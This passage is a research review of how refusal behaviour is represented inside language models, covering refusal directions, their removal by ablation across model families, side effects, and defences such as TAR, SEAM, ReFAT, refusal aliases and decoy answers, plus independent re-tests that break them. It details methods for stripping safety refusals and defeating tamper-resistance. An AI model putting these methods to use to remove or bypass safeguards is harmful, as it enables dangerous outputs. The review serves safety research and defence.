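Arditi and colleagues studied refusals of harmful requests, but models may also decline for other reasons, such as lacking an ability or missing information. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) covers 11 types of refusal and related behavior, from hate speech to requests that treat the model as a person, and computes a difference in means for each type in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

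They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs had similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were close to 0. Directions for safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled those for refusals due to missing information or abilities.

If unit vectors r and s have a cosine similarity of 0.5, removing r from s leaves s − 0.5r, which has a length of about 0.87, so most of s remains. A refusal that depends on s could therefore continue after ablating r, unless the two directions depend on something in common.

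Joad and colleagues found signs of such a common part when they added the directions. Each of the 11 made the models refuse more, and refusals of harmless requests rose about as fast as refusals of harmful ones. At the strengths they report, the hate-speech direction led Gemma and Llama to refuse every request in the test, harmful or not. Rates near 100% can hide differences between directions, but Joad and colleagues saw the same trade-off at lower strengths. The directions did differ in how they made the models refuse. Directions for missing information produced short expressions of confusion, and directions for requests that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it isn't one.

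The results for removal were less uniform. Joad and colleagues removed directions from the models and measured how many previously refused harmful requests the models stopped refusing. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 types of refusal overcame 87.1% of these refusals in Qwen, 69.5% in Llama 3 and 81.1% in Gemma 2. Directions from single types did far worse in nearly every case, and the one for general safety refusals overcame only 12.5%, 14.1% and 1.8%. Elsewhere, though, they write that removing this safety direction made refusals collapse on the safety-related types, which is hard to reconcile with such low figures. The success of the mixed direction is the firmer finding, and it fits the idea that the types of refusal share a large common part.

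They looked for that common part with a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that breaks each activation down into a few active features from a long list. A small set of features was active across all 11 types of refusal, and a larger set was active in only one or a few.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) supports this mixture of shared and specialised parts. It compared Gemma 2 9B's refusals of harmful requests with its refusals to reveal its own instructions, and found that the two refusal directions were about 75 degrees apart. Switching off the features tied to harmful content lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left the rate for requests to reveal its instructions at 100%. Switching off the features tied to questions about itself lowered the rate for requests to reveal its instructions from 100% to 35% and left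 the rate for harmful requests at 95%.

Much of the change in the model's answers about itself was in wording, however. According to a language model used to judge the answers, formal refusals had mostly turned into polite deflections, and the tested model disclosed little more than before. Khindkar and Povarova then added the harmful-content direction while the model was refusing to reveal its instructions. It still refused, but its use of safety words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Adding random directions of the same size gave rates between 1.13 and 2.16. Most of these experiments used only 10 to 20 test requests per type, so the pattern is more trustworthy than the exact rates.

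Models also refuse for lack of knowledge, by saying that they do not know the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) examines separate directions for these refusals and for safety refusals. Adding either direction generally raised the refusal rate, strongly in Llama models but only slightly in Gemma models. The added direction also affected the reason the model gave for refusing.

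Even if different types of refusal have different directions, safety refusals could still depend on just one. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested this by searching for further directions that control safety refusals. A model computes later activations from earlier ones, so removing one direction can change how much of another appears later, even when the two are at right angles. They therefore used a stricter test of independence, which required that removing any one direction barely change how strongly the model represented the others.

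Researchers found several refusal directions in the same model. Removing any one of them led to more harmful answers than interfering with a random direction did. The effect shrank with each additional direction they found, either because the search became harder or because a model contains only a few. So safety refusals have more than one cause inside the model, some stronger than others.

Results also differ by model family. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, removing one direction cut the refusal rate on a set of harmful requests from 57.5% to zero in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and from 100% to zero in Qwen, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama. The Llama experiment changed a single stage of the model. Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, removed a direction from every stage of Llama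 3.1 8B, and refusals fell from 98.4% to 9.9%. The smaller drop in the first experiment could reflect incomplete removal as easily as a second refusal mechanism, so it does not necessarily show that Llama's refusals are sturdier.

Later work narrows the claim in the 2024 paper's title. One well-chosen direction accounts for most safety refusals in most of the ordinary chat models that researchers have tested. Other directions also contribute, particularly to other types of refusal and to how refusals are worded.

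### Reasoning models

An ordinary chat model has to begin refusing or complying with its first word. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, in which it works through the request, and the decision could come at any point in it. In the revised version of *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) investigated where the decision occurs in four open-weight reasoning models with 7 to about 20 billion weights.

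They generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 requests and five final answers from each chain, then scored the answers with StrongREJECT. If whether the model would refuse were settled before it began reasoning, the scores for a request would vary as much within a chain as between chains. For many requests, they varied much less within a chain, so the chain influenced the decision. In gpt-oss-20b, the scores of answers from the same chain had an average standard deviation of only 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1.

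In a reasoning version of Llama 8B, the first sentence of the chain of thought often determined whether the model refused. For one request about identity theft, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00. The decision formed more gradually in gpt-oss-20b, whose developer had trained it to reason about its safety rules. Yamaguchi and colleagues made these comparisons on 32 requests per model, chosen because the chain of thought affected the outcome, so the results don't show how the models handle a typical harmful request.

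Ablation raised harmful compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also reduced performance more. Scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5 to 30% of their original value, which suggests that a single direction doesn't separate refusal from ability as cleanly in these models.

Halloran's results point the same way. He removed a refusal direction from three ordinary models and the reasoning model related to each. The refusal rate fell by an average of 74.4% of its starting value in the ordinary models and 29.3% in the reasoning models. In the reasoning version of Qwen3 4B, it fell only from 81.2% to 70.6%. However, two of the three reasoning models had refusal rates below 50% before the direction was removed, so their refusals were already weaker. Current open-weight releases increasingly reason before they answer, so the low cost measured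 on 2024 models may not hold for them.

### Larger and newer models

The largest model in the 2024 experiments had 72 billion weights. Shi, Chen and Shen (2026), in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, tested a mixture-of-experts model with 320 billion, which passes each word through only a few of its many parallel groups of weights. Removing the refusal direction lowered refusal rates by 41 to 89 percentage points across seven sets of harmful requests, with no detected loss of ability, while removing a random direction had no effect. Some refusals about violence, sexual content and hate persisted even when they removed up to 12 directions fitted to those subjects. The evidence comes from one model, altered and tested by the same people, but it is enough to show that size and a mixture-of-experts design don't protect refusals by themselves.

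Newer safety training might still make refusals harder to remove. The developer of one removal method had reported that older models lose their refusals easily while the latest ones resist removal. Young (2026) tested this in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* ("abliteration" is a popular name for removing refusals by ablation), comparing an older and a newer release in each of five pairs of models. He applied the same fixed effort to every model, using three or four variants of direction removal, and counted how many of 972 harmful requests each model still refused according to an automatic judge.

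| Older and newer model | Refused before removal | Refused after removal (average of variants) | Change after removal from older to newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen3.8 27B | 77%, 90% | 31%, 42% | +10.7 points |
| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 4 31B | 88%, 89% | 61%, 66% | +4.7 points |
| OLMo 2 32B, Olmo 3.1 32B | 83%, 84% | 21%, 58% | +36.9 points |
| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | 56%, 74% | 14%, 13% | −1.2 points |
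| Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 4B | 72%, 88% | 25%, 42% | +17.3 points |

Only the increase for OLMo stands out clearly. When Young repeated the removal on the two smallest models with a different random starting point, the refusal rate of a single altered model varied by about 9 points (one standard deviation), enough to produce some of the other gaps by chance. In both Qwen pairs and in Mistral, the newer model also refused more before the removal. For the small Qwen pair, the gap was 16.4 points before the removal and 17.3 after it, so the removal was about as effective on both models.

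The choice of requests also mattered. All of Gemma's increase came from 200 requests for malicious code that Young compiled himself. On those requests, the newer Gemma kept 49.3 points more refusal than the older one, but on the four public collections it kept 6.8 points less. A company that tested its new model only on Young's requests could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one that used only the public collections.

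In some cases, the variant of the method affected refusal more than the model's age did. Qwen2.5 32B still refused 3.9% of the requests after one variant and 47.4% after another. Young also tested a removal method that doesn't look for a refusal direction. With that method, the change from older to newer models ranged from 26.0 percentage points less refusal in Gemma to 34.4 points more in the larger Qwen pair, though he ran it only once per main model.

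A longer search could reduce refusals below the rates left in these experiments. On Young's own test, altered copies of the newer Qwen and OLMo models that other people had already published refused 1.4% and 0.7% of requests, while his best versions refused 14.0% and 10.8%. The experiment therefore measures what a fixed amount of effort achieves, and by that measure newer releases were not consistently harder to strip of refusals.

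### What else changes when refusals go

Arditi and colleagues checked general ability on tests of knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics. For the largest model in each of the five families, scores changed by between −1.4 and +1.5 points. Across all 13 models, only Qwen 7B and Yi 34B had any score on these tests outside the range that chance would explain. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in those five largest models. Arditi and colleagues did not find this drop surprising, because the test has questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, subjects on which a model's answers are close to refusals.

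Halloran compared these side effects with those of fine-tuning by applying both methods to the same six models. He measured refusals on StrongREJECT's requests and averaged the loss of ability over seven general tests.

| Model | Refusals: original | Refusals: fine-tuned | Refusals: direction removed | Ability lost: fine-tuned | Ability lost: direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 99.4% | 24.6% | 38.7% | 11.8% | 0.6% |
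| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.4% | 24.9% | 9.9% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 80.5% | 50.8% | 22.4% | 16.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | 81.2% | 34.8% | 70.6% | 2.8% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning | 45.4% | 21.7% | 26.2% | 14.3% | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, reasoning | 39.3% | 28.8% | 26.5% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

Each method removed more refusals than the other on three of the six models. Fine-tuning did much more damage, reducing ability by 13.4% on average, compared with 2.2% for removing the direction. The loss from removing the direction was concentrated in the reasoning models, averaging 4.0% against 0.3% for the ordinary ones, which agrees with Yamaguchi and colleagues' findings.

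Fine-tuned models also made more things up. Halloran asked each model to summarise long conversations and counted the summaries that contradicted the source. Their share rose by an average of 41.2 points after fine-tuning and fell by 1.7 points after removing the refusal direction. On TruthfulQA, the error rate rose by 8.9 points after fine-tuning and by 3.6 points after removing the direction, consistent with the small drop in accuracy that Arditi and colleagues had seen on this test.

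These figures come from one fine-tuning recipe, which mixed a small share of harmful examples with a large amount of unrelated text. That mixture probably caused some of the damage, since the Microsoft researchers who removed refusals with a single training prompt preserved most of their models' abilities. Still, the comparison shows that direction removal can be less damaging than fine-tuning. In Halloran's tests, models with a direction removed were also, on average, 27.7% more successful than fine-tuned ones at writing jailbreaks against other models.

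Removing refusals doesn't add skills that a model lacks. In an earlier experiment that Young cites, removing one direction raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50.

Tests of ability can miss changes in a model's judgement. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) looked for such changes in a task unrelated to refusals. Each model played the research director of an investment fund and predicted whether a stock would rise or fall, based on a fixed set of analysts' notes and a debate. The test covered 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks, with five predictions for each company and week. Predicting a single week's movement is close to a coin flip, so a consistent difference between models reflects an inclination rather than better forecasting.

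Fafuła compared the original versions of a Gemma 4 model and a Qwen3 model with altered versions published by someone else, across 21,600 predictions. The original models never refused the task, yet the altered Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original (uncertainty range 8.5 to 16.0), and the altered Qwen 7.4 points more often (5.0 to 9.7). These ranges allow for predictions in the same week being related.

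The task also required each model to describe a weakness in its own prediction. Both altered models used fewer words of doubt in these descriptions. Their numerical confidence ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.109 in Qwen and fell by a tiny 0.008 in Gemma.

The shift towards optimism is the better supported result, because Fafuła registered that prediction before collecting the data. He chose the list of doubt words only afterwards, and another registered prediction, about very low confidence, failed. He discarded his first run and collected the data again after finding that a faulty formatting file supplied with the altered Gemma had garbled the model's instructions.

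Both altered models came from the same publisher, so the experiment can't separate the effect of removing a refusal direction from the effect of that publisher's method. It also covers only one kind of decision, with market data from a period when prices mostly rose. A developer who uses an altered model as an agent would need to test its decisions separately, because the original model's results may not carry over.

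## Training a model to resist changes to its weights

A safeguard for an open-weight model has to be in the weights and keep working after a stranger with a limited budget trains the model further. Tamper-resistant training tries to produce such a safeguard.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem as a contest between a defender and an attacker. The defender releases a model that does well on tests of safety and general ability. The attacker then changes the weights in any way that fits a computing budget, to lower the safety score. The defence works if the safety score stays high across a broad range of strong attacks. The released model must also remain useful, because filling the weights with random numbers would keep the safety score high too.

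Most of their attacks ran for 500 steps of fine-tuning, each of which updates the weights once. They assume that nobody will use a large fraction of the computing that pre-training took, because a person with that much could train a model without safeguards. But 500 steps take far less computing than that, so a defence could survive them and still be much easier to break than a new model is to train.

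Tamirisa and colleagues accept that attackers can eventually get round tamper resistance, but they still think it is a worthwhile supplement to other protections because it increases the initial effort an attack takes. They also argue that a developer may be legally liable for failing to take reasonable care if malicious users can easily adapt its model to cause severe harm. The argument about effort is weaker if one person can break a safeguard and upload the result, because everyone else then only has to download it.

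The idea dates from 2023, when Henderson and colleagues proposed self-destructing models, which a user could fine-tune normally for harmless tasks but only with difficulty for harmful ones. They worked with small models that analyse text rather than write it. In 2024, Rosati and colleagues proposed representation noising, which trains a model until its activations on harmful text look like random noise, so that an attacker has less information to use when fine-tuning it for harmful tasks.

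### Simulating the attack during training

Tamirisa and colleagues developed Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which includes simulated attacks in the defender's training. It starts with a model that has an ordinary safeguard, which need not resist tampering. To restrict dangerous knowledge, they created this safeguard by training the model to produce random-looking activations on hazardous text while still predicting ordinary text well. For refusals, they started with a chat model that its developer had already trained to refuse.

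The main training then repeats a cycle. The software fine-tunes the current model on harmful data for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and this simulated attack is the inner loop. At several points along the way, it measures a tamper-resistance loss, which is low if the safeguard still works on the attacked weights. It also measures a second loss on the weights as they were before the attack. This one grows if the model gets worse at predicting general text, or if its activations on that text drift from those it had at the start. Finally, the software returns to the weights from before the attack, adjusts them to lower both losses and begins the next cycle. With θ for these weights, the whole procedure minimises

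λ_TR · average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain · L_retain(θ),

where the average runs over simulated attacks and the two constants set how much each loss counts.

The defender can adjust only θ, but L_TR depends on the weights after the attack, which are θ plus the sum of the attacker's updates. Working out exactly how a change in θ would alter each update takes too much computation for a model with billions of weights. TAR therefore treats the updates as fixed, finds the change that would most improve the safeguard in the attacked model, and applies that change to the original weights.

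The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. Henderson and colleagues had maximized the attacker's own loss, −log p for each target word, but that loss has no upper limit, so maximizing it can make training unstable. When Tamirisa and colleagues capped the loss, the model learned to make it very high for the first few steps of the inner loop, but it stayed low for the rest. This slowed an attacker at the start, but the attacker then recovered quickly.

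For dangerous knowledge they instead maximised entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words:

H = −Σ_j p_j log p_j.

Entropy is highest when all V words in the vocabulary have the same probability, 1/V. The attacker's loss is then log V for any target word, or about 11.8 for a vocabulary of 128,000. Making one target word improbable is a weaker requirement, since the model can still give some of the other words much higher probability than the rest. Training for high entropy after the attack eventually kept the word probabilities nearly equal at all 64 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues describe the aim as keeping the attacker's loss flat at a high value, whereas the earlier approach had only raised its starting point.

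The effect lasted longer than the simulated attacks. In one test on biosecurity text, the attacker's loss stayed above 7 for 1,000 steps, meaning the model typically gave each target word a probability below about 1 in 1,100. When an earlier method was used to remove the knowledge, the attacker's loss fell far enough within 20 steps to recover it. Outside testers later found that the results varied with the order of the attacker's data, and Tamirisa and colleagues corrected a fault in how their software shuffled it. The corrected runs agreed with one another for 500 steps, then diverged.

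### Dangerous knowledge and refusals

The main results measure knowledge rather than refusals. Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama 3 8B and tested it with multiple-choice questions that stand in for expert knowledge useful in making weapons, on which random guessing scores 25%. They then ran up to 26 different fine-tuning attacks on each model and averaged the scores. They measured general ability with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, leaving out the questions closest to the restricted subject.

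| Restricted subject | General accuracy, undefended | General accuracy, TAR | Hazardous questions, undefended | Hazardous questions, TAR before attack | Hazardous questions, TAR after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 67.3% | 54.7% | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 68.2% | 56.5% | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2% | 60.7% | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

In biosecurity, the undefended model scored 45.5 points above chance and the TAR model scored 10.2 points above chance after the attacks, so the defence removed more than three quarters of the advantage over guessing. Models with the four other defences tested on biosecurity knowledge scored between 61.3% and 66.0% after the attacks, only a little below the undefended model.

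TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. Tamirisa and colleagues ran five fine-tuning attacks on the refusal version and then tested it with a fixed set of jailbreak prompts from HarmBench. It answered an average of 63.9% of the harmful requests, against 72.5% for the same model with only its original refusal training. Those figures come from their table, while the text beside it gives 61.7% for TAR and more than 77% for models without it. A model defended by representation noising answered 74.5%, but it was an older Llama model, so the comparison is not like for like. TAR also lowered the model's score on a conversation test from 8.1 to 6.3 before any attack.

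Part of the difference may come from the loss. Maximizing entropy makes the model useless at continuing hazardous text, which suits a knowledge restriction. A refusal has to be a coherent reply, so for refusals Tamirisa and colleagues used a loss that rewards the attacked model for still preferring a refusal to a harmful answer. They note that this does not necessarily keep the attacker's loss flat. They also ran 100 cycles for refusals, compared with 750 for knowledge restriction. A more basic reason is that refusal training leaves the ability to answer in place, as the fine-tuning experiments showed, so an attacker only has to change which reply the model prefers. For a trained prohibition, TAR's results support a modest delay to the attacker, with considerable drawbacks.

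The price in general ability depends on how strongly the defender trains for resistance. Tamirisa and colleagues tried two values of λ_TR for biosecurity.

| | General accuracy | Hazardous questions after attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 67.3% | 70.5% |
| TAR, λ_TR = 1 | 62.5% | 39.9% |
| TAR, λ_TR = 4 | 54.7% | 35.2% |

The weaker setting lowered general accuracy by 4.8 points and the attacker's score by 30.6 points. The stronger setting lowered general accuracy by another 7.8 points but the attacker's score by only 4.7 more. Tamirisa and colleagues chose the stronger setting for their main results, but a developer selling a commercial model might prefer the weaker one.

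Resistance also depends on which attacks the defender simulated. One kind of attack defeated an earlier version of TAR, raising its score on the biosecurity questions to 58.7%. When TAR's developers added a short version of that attack to the inner loop, the score fell to 29.7%. They take this as evidence that developers can patch specific weaknesses. It equally suggests that an unanticipated attack may succeed, and the final version was still less reliable against some types of fine-tuning that differed from the simulated ones.

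Harmless fine-tuning still worked. Training the biosecurity model on economics raised its accuracy in that subject from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score on the hazardous questions rose by only 2 points. But attacks that failed to recover the hazardous knowledge often left the model's general accuracy low too. Tamirisa and colleagues regard that as a problem for the attacker, though they warn that an innocent user could damage the model by accidentally including restricted material in their training data.

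### Making harmful training destroy the model

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduced SEAM, a defence that causes that side effect on purpose. SEAM trains a model so that fine-tuning it on harmful data ruins its general ability.

It works on gradients, the lists of numbers that give the direction in which changing the weights would raise a loss fastest. Call the gradient on harmful examples g_a and the gradient on ordinary instructions g_b. An attacker takes steps against g_a, because that lowers the loss on harmful examples. A small step of size η changes the loss on ordinary instructions by about

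−η (g_a · g_b).

If the two gradients, g_a and g_b, point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and a step towards harmful answers also lowers the ordinary loss, so the attacker's model stays competent. SEAM therefore adds their cosine similarity to its training loss and minimises it. This pushes the gradients in opposite directions, so that each step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at ordinary tasks.

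The loss has two other terms. One raises the model's loss on harmful answers before release, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model. The other trains the model to refuse the same harmful requests, which keeps its activations stable. When Wang and colleagues left out the cosine term, attacks no longer reduced the model's general ability. Without the refusal term, the model performed close to chance even before an attack.

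Their main tests used Llama 2 7B. In one, they trained the defence on seven categories of harm and attacked with examples from the remaining categories. They measured harmfulness with a classifier that scores the answers from 0 to 100%, and general ability as the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests.

| Attack | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
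|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 51.6% | 3.8% | 50.9% |
| Weakest | 27.1% | 51.9% | 11.7% | 49.7% |
| Second | 78.5% | 50.2% | 1.5% | 47.7% |
| Third | 79.2% | 49.1% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Fourth | 79.6% | 48.8% | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| Strongest | 77.5% | 48.9% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

Wang and colleagues call this a no-win situation for the attacker, since a weak attack recovers little harmful behavior and a strong one destroys the model. The results in the table mostly support this. However, the weakest attack on unfamiliar categories just meets their definition of a compromised model, which is harmfulness above 10% and ability above 30%. Mixing harmful examples into ordinary ones also avoided the collapse. When a fifth of the data was harmful, the SEAM model kept its ability at 50.8% and had a harmfulness score of 9.5%, just under the threshold, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model.

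Before an attack, the defended model's average ability was less than a point below the original's, and it learned new harmless tasks about as well. Preparing it took roughly three times as long as the same training without the cosine term. The deterrent works only if an attacker cannot pursue harmful answers and general ability together. Wang and colleagues tried several attacks adapted to their defence, but left for future research attacks designed to preserve general ability. They also did not test very large models.

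### Defences against removal of the refusal direction

TAR and SEAM defend a model against harmful fine-tuning. Simulating the removal of the refusal direction takes far less compute than simulating fine-tuning, because it is one subtraction from the activations.

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, used ablation during training to teach models to refuse without the refusal direction. They first found that, in three models, successful prompts from four jailbreak methods all shifted the activations roughly opposite to this direction. Putting the refusal component back disabled nearly all the jailbreaks. This extended what Arditi and colleagues had seen with a single gibberish string and suggested that training against ablation would also help against jailbreaks.

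ReFAT trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and for some of them it removes the refusal direction from the activations while the model processes the request. The model can lower its loss on these only by finding other signs that a request is harmful. Because training changes the model, ReFAT recomputes the direction every four steps. To protect general ability, it also trains the model on harmless requests paired with helpful answers, without ablation.

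Under ablation, the attack success rate of Llama 3 8B was 53.3% before ReFAT and 10.4% after it. Mistral 7B went from 85.6% to 21.1% and Gemma 7B from 92.8% to 18.8%. Training on the same refusal examples without simulating ablation left the three models at 50.8%, 70.0% and 44.2%, so the simulated attack accounts for most of the gain in Llama and Mistral. Each model's MMLU score changed by less than a point, and Llama's conversation score fell from 7.24 to 6.98. ReFAT adds little compute, about half a forward pass (one run of the model over its input) per training step.

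This is a much better trade-off than TAR's for refusals, but the attack is narrower. Yu and colleagues tested ablation and jailbreak prompts but not fine-tuning, which an attacker with the weights could use instead. Some jailbreaks still worked, particularly gibberish strings that led the model to answer in another language or in unusual slang. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of requests they used to compute the direction.

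Another approach is to make the refusal direction hard to find. In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) edits the weights to disguise the difference in average activations that reveals the direction. Each edited part of the model writes a small random vector, the alias, in place of the refusal signal it would have written into the activations. Truong then adjusts the later parts that read the activations so that they respond to the alias roughly as they did to the original signal. The edits are permanent and involve no further training.

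He computed the refusal direction afresh on each defended model and removed it, as an informed attacker would. He reports a refusal score, where higher values mean more refusal. In Llama 3 8B, the score after removal was 7.85 with the defence and 5.69 without it, compared with about 10 before any attack. In Gemma 2 9B, it was −1.31 with the defence and −16.01 without it. Both are far below the unattacked model's 7.12, so the attack partly succeeded despite the defence. The score doesn't measure what share of harmful requests the attacked models would answer.

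Llama's MMLU score barely fell, from 69.1% to 68.8%. Gemma's larger improvement came with a drop in accuracy on school mathematics problems from 56.2% to 33.6%. Truong attributes this drop to the more extensive edits that an automatic search chose for Gemma, and thinks a better search might reduce it. Developers also have to apply the defence before the first release, because an attacker can ignore the disguised copy if the original weights are already public.

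### Decoy answers

Russinovich, first author of the Microsoft work that removed refusals with a single training prompt, accepts in *Fool's Gold* (2026) that attackers will remove refusals and tries to make the answers they then get untrustworthy. His defended model still refuses hazardous requests. Once someone has removed its refusal direction, many of its answers are fluent and confident but contain an error that would make the procedure fail.

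The training resembles ReFAT, with a different target. Its first stage minimises

L = L_decoy + L_refuse + λ·L_KL.

L_decoy is the loss on false answers while the software simulates removing the refusal direction. L_refuse is the loss on the model's own refusals in its normal state. L_KL grows as the model's probabilities on harmless text drift from those of the original model. A second stage samples answers from the attacked model and trains it to prefer the flawed ones to the usable ones.

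A harmless experiment shows that a behavior can depend on the attack in this way. Russinovich trained a model to write a meaningless marker in reply to certain prompts. When trained under a simulated attack, the model wrote the marker in 0.55% of replies before a real attack and 99.98% after. With ordinary training, it wrote the marker in 78.31% of replies before the attack and 0.14% after.

He then applied the decoy training to eight models with 9 to 122 billion weights and ran a new attack on each. A language model judged whether each answer had a fatal flaw, an error that would make the procedure fail without a layperson knowing why. In seven of the models, 51 to 90% of the answers to unfamiliar hazardous requests had such a flaw, compared with 2 to 45% for attacked models without the decoy training. The smallest model reached only 20% and failed the test he had set in advance.

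The usual measures of attack success score compliance, so they don't detect this. On requests close to the defence's subject, the attacked Qwen3 14B averaged 0.74 on StrongREJECT with the defence and 0.79 without it. But the judge found fatal flaws in 91% of the defended model's answers and 32% of the undefended model's.

Russinovich argues for it on the grounds that an attacker would have to verify every critical detail, because acting on a hazardous procedure takes time and money and nothing marks the false answers. The attacker has to repeat this checking for each new question, but only has to remove the refusals once. The method can also succeed without blocking every answer, because a source that is often wrong without warning is much less useful.

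An attacker can recover some of that value by asking repeatedly. Russinovich took 64 answers to each of 24 requests and combined the details on which they agreed most often. This reconstructed a fully correct procedure for 8.3% of the requests with Qwen3 14B and 62.5% with the larger Qwen3.5 27B, so the defence gives the larger model little protection against repeated requests. If the attacker could also check any detail the model proposed, the figure for Qwen3 14B rose to 41.7%. Fine-tuning the same model further on another model's unverified answers cut its share of flawed answers from 83.4% to 29.5%.

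The defended models scored within 2 points of the originals on school mathematics, and their refusals were almost unchanged. Some did worse on a test of laboratory knowledge. Even with no attack, the defended gpt-oss-20b gave a specific wrong value about 5 percentage points more often than the original. Training took about 30 hours for a model with 31 billion weights. Decoys, like refusal aliases, are useless if an undefended copy of the model is public.

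False answers also create a new risk, because people may use a modified copy without knowing that it contains decoys. Russinovich says developers would have to disclose them. A wrong procedure can also be dangerous. In his audit, 6.9% of the defended models' outputs might have increased the hazard, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed outputs from undefended models. He therefore treats making decoys that reliably fail safely as an unsolved problem and an obstacle to deployment.

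## Independent tests and theoretical limits of tamper resistance

Nearly all the results for TAR, SEAM and the other defences came from the people who designed them. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-tested two of these defences, representation noising and TAR. They chose these two because the developers had specified which attacks each defence should withstand, and they used only those fine-tuning attacks. For representation noising, they tested whether the model would answer harmful requests. For TAR, they tested only the version that restricts knowledge of biological weapons, because its developers had claimed little success with refusals.

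### Small changes that reversed the results

In the published tests of representation noising, the model was trained on the attacker's examples in the same order every time, so repeating a test gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. The published scores fell within the range they found, but at two of the three learning rates, the most harmful run left the defended model about as harmful as the undefended one. An attacker can also repeat an attack and keep the most harmful model.

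TAR's results varied in the same way. Its developers had reported that accuracy on the biosecurity questions stayed near the 25% expected from guessing after two of the attacks and reached about 45% after a third. Over five runs of each attack, the best run exceeded 60% for every attack, close to the original model's accuracy.

The attacks on both defences also became more reliable when Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' own training program with a widely used open-source one. With the open-source program, the attacked representation-noising model was as harmful as the undefended model.

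They also investigated why some attacks on TAR failed. In those runs, the first few updates were abnormally large and the model's loss rose sharply, which they suspect damaged the model. A slight change to the training schedule mostly prevented this, and the attack then recovered most of the knowledge every time. Some of TAR's protection therefore seems to have come from unstable training, which attackers who know about it can avoid.

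TAR's developers averaged its results over 28 biosecurity attacks, which also made it look stronger. Twenty of the attacks were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data with different settings. Only two used LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that needs little compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. LoRA largely broke TAR, as the developers had reported, but two attacks out of 28 have little effect on an average. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 25% and two raised it to 65%, the average would be about 28%, even though attackers would choose one of the two that worked.

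Even the format of the questions affected the score. The standard test compares the probabilities a model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and the first published TAR model scored about 25% on it. When Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in an ordinary chat format and had GPT-4o or a person read the answers, the model scored above 45%. TAR's developers independently found that biology text had contaminated the data meant to preserve the model's ordinary knowledge, and they released a corrected model that no longer had this weakness.

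However, the corrected model was much worse at harmless biology. Qi and colleagues asked it 100 basic questions, such as what microbiology is, and it often replied with nonsense. Wider tests showed more damage, including to the model's refusals.

| Test | Undefended | TAR, first model | TAR, corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
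| Programming problems | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered, first collection | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
| Harmful requests answered, second collection | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

A developer who checked only MMLU would have seen a drop of about ten points and missed the near-total loss of mathematical ability. In the last two rows, training a model to lose one kind of knowledge also weakened its trained refusals on other subjects. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may have forgotten some of its refusal training, as happens in fine-tuning on harmless data.

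Neither defence seems to have removed the information it targeted. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the model defended with representation noising largely went back to answering harmful requests. Fine-tuning the TAR model on ordinary text, where its training was supposed to preserve performance, restored much of its accuracy on the biosecurity questions. Harmless data couldn't have taught either model what it had lost, so the information must still have been there. Similarly, gentle fine-tuning in the letter-counting experiments hid an old skill without deleting it.

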